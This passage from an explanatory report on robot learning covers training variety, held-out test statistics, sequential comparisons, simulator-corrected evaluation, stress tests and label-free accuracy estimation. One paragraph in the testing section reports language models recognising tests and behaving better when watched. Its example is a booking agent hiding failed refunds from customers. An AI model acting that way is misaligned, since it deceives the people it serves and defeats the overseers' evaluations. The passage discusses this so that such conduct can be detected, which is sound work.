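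They also tried a "stair" pattern, which changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes. For example, after raising the table, the company leaves it high while it changes the plate. This takes the same number of settings but produces more varied combinations. In two kitchens absent from the new demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts after training on the stair pattern, 24 after training on a pattern that returned to the ordinary setting before each change, and one after training on a single setting. In simulation with five factors, only the stair pattern did much better than random choice.

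### When factors interact

Varying factors separately works badly when they jointly determine what the robot has to do. The fork robot handled eight of nine new combinations of fork type and table texture, but only two of nine combinations of fork position and table height. Position and height both affect the grasp, so a new combination could require a movement that wasn't in its training data.

With five factors of ten values each, changing one factor at a time from a fixed starting point takes 46 settings, but covers only 19 of the 100 possible pairs of values for any two factors. Covering all the pairs takes at least 100 settings, and a standard construction does it for all five factors in 121, out of 100,000 possible combinations.

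Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, measured the benefit of covering pairs. Their simulated robot had to put one of four objects in one of four containers, then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks.

| Training tasks | What they cover | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each object, container and button once | 0.4% on the other 60 tasks |
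| 16 | Every pair of values once | 78.2% on the other 48 tasks |
| 64 | Every combination | 78.6% on all tasks |

When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because there were more demonstrations of each one. The robot trained on four tasks had apparently learned the movements but not how to follow new combinations of instructions. One further demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success rate on the other 60 from 0.4% to 54.7%.

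The developer also has to notice which parts of a task depend on each other. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang and colleagues found that, with the number of training tasks held constant, covering more pairs of first object and second container improved success on new tasks and made the robot less likely to put both objects in the same container. They warn that longer tasks may require covering combinations of three or more parts.

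Some combinations can't be inferred from their parts. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, give the example of a lamp on the left that points right and a lamp on the right that points left. Each lights the object on the table, but would leave it in the dark if it pointed the other way. Their method starts with a few combinations that together include every value of each factor, tests the robot on all combinations, adds demonstrations where it does badly, and repeats. They report an improvement of more than 45% with five to ten times fewer demonstrations than collection without this strategy, but ByteDance evaluated its own method, with only five trials per condition. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) also proposes collecting new demonstrations for under-represented factors.

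Adding the missing combination once may not be enough. Early in their procedure, Xiao and colleagues found that the robot still did badly with dark, irregular objects such as towels, even though its training data already included them. It needed more demonstrations of these than of easier objects.

### Finding the axis that most needs data

The axis on which the robot fails most often isn't always the one where more data would help most. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the benefit of more data on each axis from demonstrations the company already has:

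1. Remove all the demonstrations that vary one axis, such as lighting, and train a policy on the rest.
2. Put the removed demonstrations back in stages, training a new policy each time. About four policies are often enough.
3. Test each policy in conditions where all the axes vary, and fit a power law relating its failure rate to the total number of demonstrations.
4. Repeat for the other axes, then extend each curve to see how much the extra demonstrations would reduce failures.

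Suppose the company has 100 demonstrations, including 40 that vary the lighting and 40 that vary the table height, and the robot fails in 40% of tests. Trained without the lighting demonstrations, it fails in 50%, and without the table-height ones, in 42%. Extrapolating from just these points gives a failure rate of about 30% after adding 100 demonstrations with varied lighting, and about 37% after adding 100 with varied table heights. The company should spend the money on lighting, even if table height causes more of the current failures.

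Across five simulated tasks, policies trained with 100 extra demonstrations chosen in this way succeeded 66.9% of the time on average. The average was 58.5% when all the new demonstrations went to the axis with the lowest success rate, and 55.4% when every axis got an equal share.

Whether to concentrate the budget or spread it depends on how much the curves differ. When a real robot had to put a computer mouse in a drawer, 20 extra demonstrations on the best pair of axes gave a success rate of 58.3%. Spreading them over all the axes in proportion to their predicted benefit gave 31.3%, though each policy had only about 15 trials. In a simulated pick-and-place task where the axes mattered about equally, spreading gave 67.5% and concentrating gave 62.0%.

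The method needs many training runs, so Zha and colleagues usually drew one curve for a pair of axes, which took 12 policies for five axes. Replacing the robot trials with a measure of how similarly the policy's network represented the test and training images worked nearly as well. The curves become less reliable the further they extend, so a company with a large budget should collect part of the data and then redraw them. Since each demonstration varied only one axis, the curves can miss failures that occur only when two axes change together.

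### When added variety does harm

Adding more demonstrations can make the agent worse if they are the wrong ones. In a simulated task where the robot pulls a cube with a tool, sharing 20 extra demonstrations equally among the visual axes gave a success rate of 62.7%, but sharing 100 gave 56.6%. With Re-Mix, another way of dividing the demonstrations, success fell from 61.9% to 28.7%. Zha and colleagues tested each policy about 4,000 times, so chance in the tests is unlikely to explain such a large fall, though training runs also vary.

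More data can also fail to help with conditions far from those in training. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Data Mixture in Training Un-assures Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained image classifiers on pictures that were either upright or rotated by 60 degrees. As they added more of these pictures, errors fell on rotations close to those in training, but errors on very different rotations did not fall steadily and sometimes rose. This is only indirect evidence about adding environments, because the experiment increased the number of pictures without increasing their variety, and it tested image classifiers rather than agents.

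Variety also uses up the network's capacity and the training budget. In CoinRun, the smaller network got worse at its training levels as their number grew. When the number of demonstrations is fixed, adding settings leaves fewer for each one. Variety can also hinder an agent that keeps learning, as in Banyan, where agents with the most variety improved little on each new set of tasks.

Too much variation in training can make an agent overcautious. Suppose a robot can't tell whether a plate is wet. If it carries plates quickly, it always succeeds with dry ones and always drops wet ones. If it carries them slowly, it runs out of time on 20% of all plates. In real homes where 5% of plates are wet, moving quickly succeeds 95% of the time and moving slowly 80%. But if the simulator makes 40% of plates wet, moving quickly succeeds only 60% of the time in training, so the robot learns to go slowly.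 In those homes, it then succeeds 15 percentage points less often than it would by moving quickly. Developers could simulate a more realistic share of wet plates, or add a sensor that detects them so that the robot can adjust its speed.

Some unfamiliar tasks may not require retraining. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to turn a few demonstrations into reusable routines, which the system adapts to each scene and checks as it goes. It succeeded in 92.4% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO robot tasks with altered conditions, without any change to the models' weights. The repeated reasoning makes it slower than an ordinary policy, but for a company that needs only one new task, a few demonstrations may cost less than another round of data collection.

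### A rule for each situation

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| A simulator is available, but the real conditions are uncertain | Randomise over the plausible range, widening it as the agent improves |
| The agent already solves most simulated levels | Replay levels it sometimes solves, and avoid near-copies |
| Random levels rarely contain a known difficulty | Make a few levels by hand |
| Factors have separate effects | Change one at a time, keeping the earlier changes |
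| Two factors together determine the right action | Cover every pair of their values |
| More data on one axis would clearly help most | Spend the budget on that axis |
| All axes would benefit about equally | Spread the budget over them |
| Performance is also falling in the training environments | Stop adding environments, and try more data per setting or a larger network |

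## Testing an agent in conditions it has not met

After training, the developer tests the agent in environments that played no part in training. A test in 50 unseen homes will expose a robot that usually fails. To claim with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds in at least 80% of such homes, the developer needs it to succeed in at least 45 of the 50, which only a very good robot is likely to do.

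### Planning the test

A held-out test has six steps:

1. Write down the claim, such as "the robot clears the table in at least 80% of homes of this kind", along with what counts as a cleared table and how much help a person may give.
2. Describe the homes that the claim covers, and draw the test homes from them at random.
3. Decide how many homes to visit, how many attempts to make in each, and how to choose the starting positions.
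4. Keep the test homes out of training and out of every decision during development, including which network to use and when to stop training.
5. If there are several policies to compare, run them all in each home from the same starting positions, in a random order.
6. Have someone who doesn't know which policy is running score the attempts against written criteria.

The company states its claim before testing because, once it has seen the results, it can usually find a claim to fit them. If the robot drops glass plates, the company may be tempted to decide that glass plates were never part of the job. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) also recommends fixing the plan before the first trial. It warns against adding trials until there are enough good results, and against letting conditions change during the test, for example as the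 light fades at sunset.

Drift matters most when there are many policies to compare. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues compared 21 policies in each experiment. They placed the object, then ran and scored all 21 policies from that position in shuffled order. They repeated this from four more positions before moving the robot to the next environment, so no policy had all its trials in the best light.

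### What a count of successes can support

Vincent and colleagues tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts in a new setting with no other red object in view, and in 4 of 50 when there was one. From these counts they calculated 95% lower bounds of 64.1% and 3.5% on the true success rates.

The lower bound is roughly the lowest true success rate that could plausibly have produced the result. A robot with a true success rate of 64% would succeed at least 38 times in 50 attempts only about one time in 20. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could therefore accept the robot in the first setting but not in the second. Using the measured rate of 76% to decide would be less cautious, because a measured rate is too high about as often as it is too low.

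The same reasoning gives the number of successes a test requires. The table assumes one attempt per home and a claim of at least 80% success with 95% confidence.

| Homes tested | Successes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 23% | 49% |
| 50 | 45 | 62% | 96% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% | over 99% |

A robot that works in 90% of homes would therefore fail the 50-home test more than a third of the time. A failed test of this size means only that the company can't yet rule out that the robot works in fewer than 80% of homes.

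Ruling out rare failures takes many more trials. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.01, this drops below 5% at 299 trials, so a company needs 299 trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. If one trial fails, the company needs 473 trials in all. After 50 trials without a failure, it can claim only that the rate is under about 6%.

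### Counting homes instead of attempts

These calculations treat every trial as independent, but two attempts in the same home share a table, lighting and sink, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Lin and colleagues tested a pouring robot five times in each of eight environments. Its success rates were 80, 40, 100, 80, 100, 100, 80 and 100%, an average of 85%. If the 40 attempts were independent, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96%.

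The safer method treats each environment's average as a single result. The eight averages have a standard deviation of 20.7 points. Dividing by the square root of 8 gives a standard error (the typical error of the overall average) of 7.3 points. Multiplying that by 2.36, the appropriate factor for eight results, gives a margin of 17 points and an interval of about 68% to 100%. The published standard deviation is 19.4 because it divides by eight instead of seven, which would give an interval of 69% to 100%. Both calculations use only the eight averages, so the intervals would be the same if each average came from 500 attempts.

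Extra attempts can still make each average more accurate. With five attempts per environment, chance alone would produce a spread of about 16 points even if the robot were equally good everywhere, so these results don't establish how much the environments really differ. If there are m homes with k attempts in each, the standard error is

√(B/m + W/(mk)),

where B is the variance of the true success rate between homes and W is the average variance between attempts within a home. More attempts per home shrink only the second term.

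Suppose a robot succeeds 85% of the time on average, and its true success rate varies between homes with a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Test | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 homes, 5 attempts each | 40 | 7.4 points |
| 8 homes, 500 attempts each | 4,000 | 5.3 points |
| 40 homes, 1 attempt each | 40 | 5.6 points |

Forty attempts in 40 homes are nearly as informative as 4,000 attempts in eight homes. A second attempt in each home may still be worth the few minutes it takes, because it helps the developer tell whether the robot can't handle that home or just failed by chance.

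### Stopping a comparison early

A developer comparing two policies will want to stop testing once one is clearly better. With an ordinary statistical test, however, each extra check of the results increases the risk of wrongly declaring a difference. If the two policies are equally good and the developer checks five times at the 5% level, the overall risk is about 14%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a method called STEP to avoid this problem. The developer chooses the acceptable risk and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, STEP uses the two success counts to determine whether to stop, spreading the risk over all possible stopping points.

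In one comparison of two versions of a towel-folding robot, one succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and the other in 92%. STEP would have established the difference after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum chosen in advance. Smaller differences take many more trials to establish. A robot that put a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% of the time when a fifth of the scenes were meant to contain distracting objects, and 59% when two fifths were. A hundred trials of each were not enough to establish a difference, and if those were the true rates, the developer would have to plan for about 500.

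The same method can test whether one policy generalises. A robot that cleaned up spills succeeded 80% of the time with a familiar type of towel and mug, and 28% with a different towel and mug. STEP detected the drop after only 8 to 13 trials in each condition. But every trial in the new condition used the same checkered towel and tall cyan mug, so the result doesn't show how the robot would do with other towels and mugs.

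Scoring partial progress can save further trials. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a robot that completes 90% of a task gets the same zero as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score),

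where ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better on average, the evidence has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new policy better. If the new policy scores 1 every time, the old one scores 0.5 and ξ stays at 0.5, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.25, which takes it past 20 after 14 pairs. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of success or failure.

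### Adding simulated trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials cheaply, but it may be wrong about how well the robot will do in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials both ways. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real average is

average score in the additional simulated trials + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

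Suppose a robot scores 0.75 on average in 700 simulated settings. In 60 other settings, it averages 0.72 in simulation and 0.62 in reality. The simulator overstates the score by 0.10 in those 60 settings, so the estimate of the robot's real average score is 0.75 minus 0.10, or 0.65.

The correction comes from only 60 pairs, so it has its own uncertainty, which more simulation can't reduce. Badithela and colleagues took a robot that had learned to pick up a tomato and tested it on other objects. With 60 real trials, adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the interval for its average score only from 0.187 to 0.160.

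The benefit depends on how well each object's simulated score predicts its real one. The tests also covered π0, the predecessor of π0.5, after further training on seven objects.

| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato robot, other objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | about −0.05 | none |

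The last two rows use the same robot and the same simulator. The fourth starting position was hard in both simulation and reality, which accounted for much of the agreement between them. Among the three easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict the small differences in real performance. A good correlation in one test therefore doesn't guarantee a good correlation in another, even with the same simulator.

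A weak correlation between real and simulated scores doesn't help. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the correction is noisier than the real scores alone, and the developer would do better to use only the real scores than to apply this formula.

The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated settings come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet this assumption because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed. They took the extra simulated objects from another collection and removed those with no real counterpart.

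Learned world models could replace hand-built simulators. These are networks that start from a picture or a description and generate video of what would happen if the robot took certain actions. They make it much quicker to set up a new kitchen, but the video can show events that would never happen, such as a plate passing through a shelf. Badithela and colleagues report that rankings of policies in simulation have often matched rankings in reality, but they leave for future work whether world models match reality trial by trial. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the predicted success rates are accurate. A world model that predicts success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% for three policies has ranked them correctly even if their real rates are 60%, 40% and 20%.

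A developer may need only a ranking to decide which real trials to run. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from a simulator or world model to plan real trials comparing several policies. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so dividing a 5% risk of error equally would leave about 0.1% for each pair, and every comparison would need many trials. The method instead gives more of the risk to the pairs that these estimates suggest are easiest to tell apart. Once it has settled a pair, it passes that pair's share to the others. If the simulator was wrong, the test may take longer, but the risk of a wrong ranking stays within the limit. The method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier methods with a similar guarantee.

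### Changing one condition at a time

A test in randomly chosen homes estimates how often the robot fails, but gives little indication of why. A stress test changes one condition at a time, such as the position of the camera, and measures how far the score falls.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, did this on seven axes, using simulated tasks on which many robot controllers already scored over 90%. π0 scored 94.2% under the original conditions, but 15.8% with new camera views and 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. Some changes were large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away. Lighting and background changes usually did less damage, which fits Xie and colleagues' ranking of visual axes.

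One controller, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, scored 97.6% under the original conditions. It then received further training on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied conditions.

| Changed condition | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
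| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout of objects | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The same system generated the training runs and the test conditions. The large improvement with new camera views therefore shows that the robot learned to cope with camera changes of this kind, but it could still fail with a different kind, such as a lens that distorts the image. The robot still coped very poorly with changes to the arm's starting position.

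A small drop in success can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell little when instructions were reworded, but Fei and colleagues found that on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When they changed what the instruction asked for, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object. Rewording could not have revealed this, because it leaves the correct action unchanged. A stress test should therefore include some changes that require a different action.

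Testing one change at a time can underestimate the damage from several at once. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time in ordinary conditions, 80% with a new camera view and 80% in dim light. If the two changes acted independently, it would succeed about 67% of the time with both (0.80 × 0.80 / 0.95). When Fei and colleagues combined pairs of changes, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicted. Homes usually differ in many respects at once, so stress tests can't replace trials in real homes.

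The scores are already out of date, since the system from Nie and colleagues has done better on LIBERO-Plus. But its overall success rate is an average, so a developer considering the system would still need its score on each axis.

### How a good score can mislead

A test home may be a near-copy of a training home. If the developer recorded data in one flat and tests in the identical flat next door, a robot that has memorised the first will do well in the second. The developer can check for this by finding the most similar training home for each test home, then comparing scores between the half of the test homes with the closest matches and the other half. If the robot does much better in the half with the closest matches, the overall score probably overstates its ability to generalise. Similarly, a language model's training text may contain the test questions or close variants of them.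 One sign of this is a sharp drop in the model's score on newly written tasks of the same difficulty. Another is a drop when the developer changes only the names and numbers in the questions.

Reusing the same test homes can inflate a robot's score even if no data from them enters training. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a robot that all succeed 80% of the time, tries each in the same 50 homes and keeps the best. If luck affects each version independently, the winner will score about 90% on average, though it is no better than the rest. Its score will tend to fall back to 80% in new homes. The company can use one set of homes for everyday decisions and keep another for a single final test. If it changes the robot after seeing the final results, it needs new homes for the next final test.

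A robot can have a high average success rate and still do badly in one group of homes. If 10 of 200 test homes are farmhouses, and the robot fails in half of those but nowhere else, it still succeeds in 97.5% of homes. The company should list the important groups before the test and report each one separately. A random sample may contain too few farmhouses for a useful estimate, so the company can test extra ones and then weight the results by how common farmhouses are among its customers. Even if the robot succeeds in every farmhouse tested, the company needs to test at least 14 to claim a success rate of at least 80% there.

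A language model may recognise that it is being tested, as the models studied by Schoen and colleagues did more often after training, and may then behave better than it would in use. Its written reasoning sometimes mentions the test, but reasoning that never does is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised it. A developer may also notice that the model behaves worse after they remove clues, such as invented company names or a file that makes cheating suspiciously easy. For a booking agent, they could build test cases from real customer requests and compare the agent's conduct in the test with its conduct at work. If the agent hides failed refunds from real customers but never does so in the test, the test is not measuring the conduct that matters.

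### When the customers change

A test result applies to the population that the test homes came from. Vincent and colleagues point out that their own bounds are valid only for the environment in which the trials took place. A company that tests only in the homes of this year's customers can't assume the same success rate next year if it starts selling in another country.

If only the mix of homes changes, the company can reuse its results for each type of home. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of flats and 60% of farmhouses. Its overall success rate is 91.5% with nine flats for every farmhouse, and 77.5% with equal numbers of each.

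This weighting works only for kinds of home that the company has tested. If it begins selling to people on houseboats, weighting the results from flats and farmhouses will not give the robot's success rate on houseboats. The company has to run trials there or find another way to estimate the robot's performance.

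## Estimating performance in a new setting without labels or trials

Suppose the company has thousands of photographs of kitchens on houseboats, but no record of the right actions in them, and it isn't yet safe to test the robot there. Several methods can estimate performance from unlabelled inputs like these. On image benchmarks, their estimates are often accurate to within a few percentage points, but they tend to be too optimistic, especially where performance has fallen most.

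Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. The robot might use one to decide whether a plate can go in the dishwasher.

### Why no method always works

Suppose all the plates on the houseboats are made of an unfamiliar plastic, and the classifier labels them dishwasher-safe. Its accuracy on them is 100% if the plastic withstands the heat and 0% if it melts. Without labels or trials, the two cases look the same, as they did with the unfamiliar cupboard door.

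*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even a developer with perfect knowledge of the old setting and the new inputs can't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without assuming enough about the change to determine the probability of each answer for each new input. With those probabilities, the developer could also build the best possible classifier.

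Different assumptions can give different estimates from the same data. Suppose half the plates in the training homes are dishwasher-safe, and 10% of the safe plates and 60% of the unsafe ones are patterned. A classifier that labels patterned plates unsafe and plain ones safe is right 75% of the time. On the houseboats, 50% of plates are patterned, compared with 35% in the training homes.

- If patterned plates are as likely to be unsafe as before, and so are plain ones, the classifier's accuracy is 77%.
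- If unsafe plates have become more common, but safe and unsafe plates are each as likely to have a pattern as before, then 80% of the plates are unsafe and its accuracy is 66%.

The first assumption, called covariate shift, lets the developer reweight old results as with the flats and farmhouses, this time by giving more weight to results on patterned plates. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as the common assumption in this field.

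Assuming covariate shift also doesn't guarantee that learning will work in a new setting. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that reweighting the training data can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the learner can't tell from its data which task it faces.

### Confidence on the new inputs

A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the class it picks. The simplest estimate of its accuracy in a new setting is its average confidence on the new inputs. This works if the classifier is calibrated on those inputs, meaning, for example, that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Developers can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled data. But those labels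 come from the old setting, and a classifier calibrated on old data is often overconfident elsewhere.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which doesn't take the confidence values literally:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled examples from the old setting that it didn't train on.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these examples with confidence above it equals the accuracy.
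3. Use the share of new inputs above the same threshold as the estimate of accuracy in the new setting.

Here is a small example in which the classifier gets eight of the ten old examples right:

| Examples | Confidence, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Ten old | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 |
| Ten new | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.82, 0.75, 0.68, 0.62, 0.60, 0.56, 0.52 |

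Eight of the ten old examples have confidence above a threshold of 0.65, which matches the old accuracy of 80%. Six of the ten new examples are above it, so the estimated accuracy on the new examples is 60%. Using their average confidence as the estimate would give 74%. A third method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy and gives 71%. A real estimate would need far more than ten examples.

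The method assumes only that the number of errors will keep matching the number of inputs below the threshold, so the eight old examples above the threshold don't have to be the eight that the classifier got right. Garg and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in a simple model where the classifier relies partly on a spurious feature and only the strength of that feature's link to the right answer changes. If the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values in the new setting, the method can overestimate accuracy. It would also fail on the melting plastic plates if the classifier were confident about them.

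### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train the same network twice on the same data, with different random seeds, and measure how often the two versions disagree on the new inputs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, 2021) found that on several image datasets the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. This is surprising because two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them.

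They explain the match between disagreement and error by calibration across training runs. Suppose 80% of runs would label a certain group of plates safe, and 80% of those plates really are safe. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it labels a safe plate unsafe (0.2 × 0.8) or an unsafe plate safe (0.8 × 0.2), so its error rate is 32%. Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one picks "safe" and the other "unsafe", which also happens 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

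Disagreement can fail to match error in a new setting. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others, disagreement roughly equalled error in many cases, but not from photographs to cartoons or between photographs and sketches in either direction. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration across runs can get worse as disagreement rises, and that checking calibration requires labels.

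Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. If two CoinRun agents both run to the end of the level and ignore the coin, their perfect agreement wrongly suggests that neither makes errors.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on the same classifiers. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. "New kinds" means types of object that were not in the training data but belong to classes that were, such as a new breed of dog.

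| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 13 broad classes, familiar kinds | 10.9 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| 13 broad classes, new kinds | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in all five rows. But on three other collections with new kinds of object, its average error was between 11 and 18 points. Estimates with errors that large would be of little use to a company deciding whether a robot can handle unfamiliar crockery.

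### A line through many models

A developer may have several models and want to know which will do best in the new setting. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on old and new data. In many cases the results lay almost exactly on a line,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, and a and b are constants. For satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation between models. If the line slopes upwards, the model with the best accuracy on old data should also do best on new data.

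Accuracy on old data can also be a very poor predictor of accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy (no better than guessing) to 95% on samples from the new hospital. On wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a line fitted to one type of model may not apply to another. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data.

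Drawing the line directly requires labels from the new setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this. Among neural networks, agreement between pairs of models on old and new inputs also tends to follow a line, with nearly the same a and b. This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones.
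2. Fit a line to these results after applying Φ⁻¹. If they don't lie close to a line, don't rely on the method.
3. Put each model's old accuracy into the formula for the line to estimate its new accuracy.

For the satellite images, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. It therefore predicts 86.5% accuracy on the new images for a model with 90% on the old ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 85.5%, one point lower.

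A refined version, which also uses each model's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.3 points on the satellite images. On the tissue samples, agreement didn't follow a line, which correctly indicated that the estimates were unreliable. The average error there was 5.5 points, still less than half the 11.9 points for thresholded confidence. The method needs at least three models. These can be copies of one network saved at different stages of training, but the estimates are then slightly worse.

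The check in step 2 is an advantage over the other methods, but it relies on a pattern seen in past experiments. Agreement and accuracy may not follow the same line on a houseboat, where the models may all rely on the same spurious feature.

### A cautious limit on the error

A company deciding whether a robot is safe to use may care more about not overestimating its accuracy than about being right on average. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, provide an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original one on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The limit is

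new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs) + sampling allowance.

If the critic gave the correct answers, its disagreement with the original classifier would equal the classifier's error, and the first two terms would add up to exactly the new error. The correct answers are unknown, but they were not chosen to disagree with the classifier, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that a critic trained to disagree as much as possible will show at least as large an increase in disagreement as the correct answers would.

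Suppose the classifier's error on old inputs is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of old inputs and 30% of new ones. The limit is then 35% plus the sampling allowance. For 99% confidence, the allowance is about 3 points with 10,000 old and 10,000 new inputs, but about 19 points with 68 new ones.

They tested the method on 11 collections of images, with these results for classifiers trained in the usual ways:

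| Method | Average error of the estimate | Cases where it did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Limit from the critic | 15.0 points | 99% |

Thresholded confidence therefore overstated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. The critic's limit was much safer but often too pessimistic, so a company relying on it would sometimes reject a classifier that was good enough.

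The critic can use only what the original network has extracted from the images. If the network represents plastic plates the same way as china ones, the critic can't disagree about the plastic plates without also disagreeing about the china ones, and the limit will be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg found a similar weakness in networks trained to represent old and new inputs similarly, for which the limit held in only 75% of cases.

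### Results with foundation models

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. Their broad training may make them less fragile, but a developer still has to find out which one works in a particular place. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for use in a new hospital without any labels from it. Across three changes of hospital, the rank correlation with true performance was as high as 0.943, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With six models, that means only two neighbours in the ranking are swapped. As with simulators, a good ranking doesn't show how accurate any of the models is.

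A foundation model can also help estimate the accuracy of a smaller, specialised classifier. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence may stop tracking accuracy in a new setting, and that agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong. Its method adjusts the foundation model's predictions to fit the classifier's, then uses the two together as a reference for estimating accuracy. The method generally did better than earlier ones, but it could still fail if both models had learned the same wrong association.

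*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) proposes training a model to predict a classifier's accuracy from measures of how far new data differ from the classifier's training data. The model learns from other classifiers whose accuracy is already known, so it may predict poorly when a new change is unlike those it learned from. Garg and colleagues saw this problem with a simpler method of the same type. They used labelled data to correct the difference-of-confidences estimate on familiar kinds of living things, then applied the correction to new kinds. The correction reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but thresholded confidence had an average error of 10.2 without using any labels from changed settings.

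### When errors affect what comes next

All the methods so far estimate accuracy on separate inputs. But a policy's mistakes change what it sees next, so even rare errors can add up, as they did over the sidewalk robots' routes. If the policy can recover from mistakes, its success depends on how well it handles a dropped fork or a half-loaded rack, which photographs of tidy kitchens don't show.

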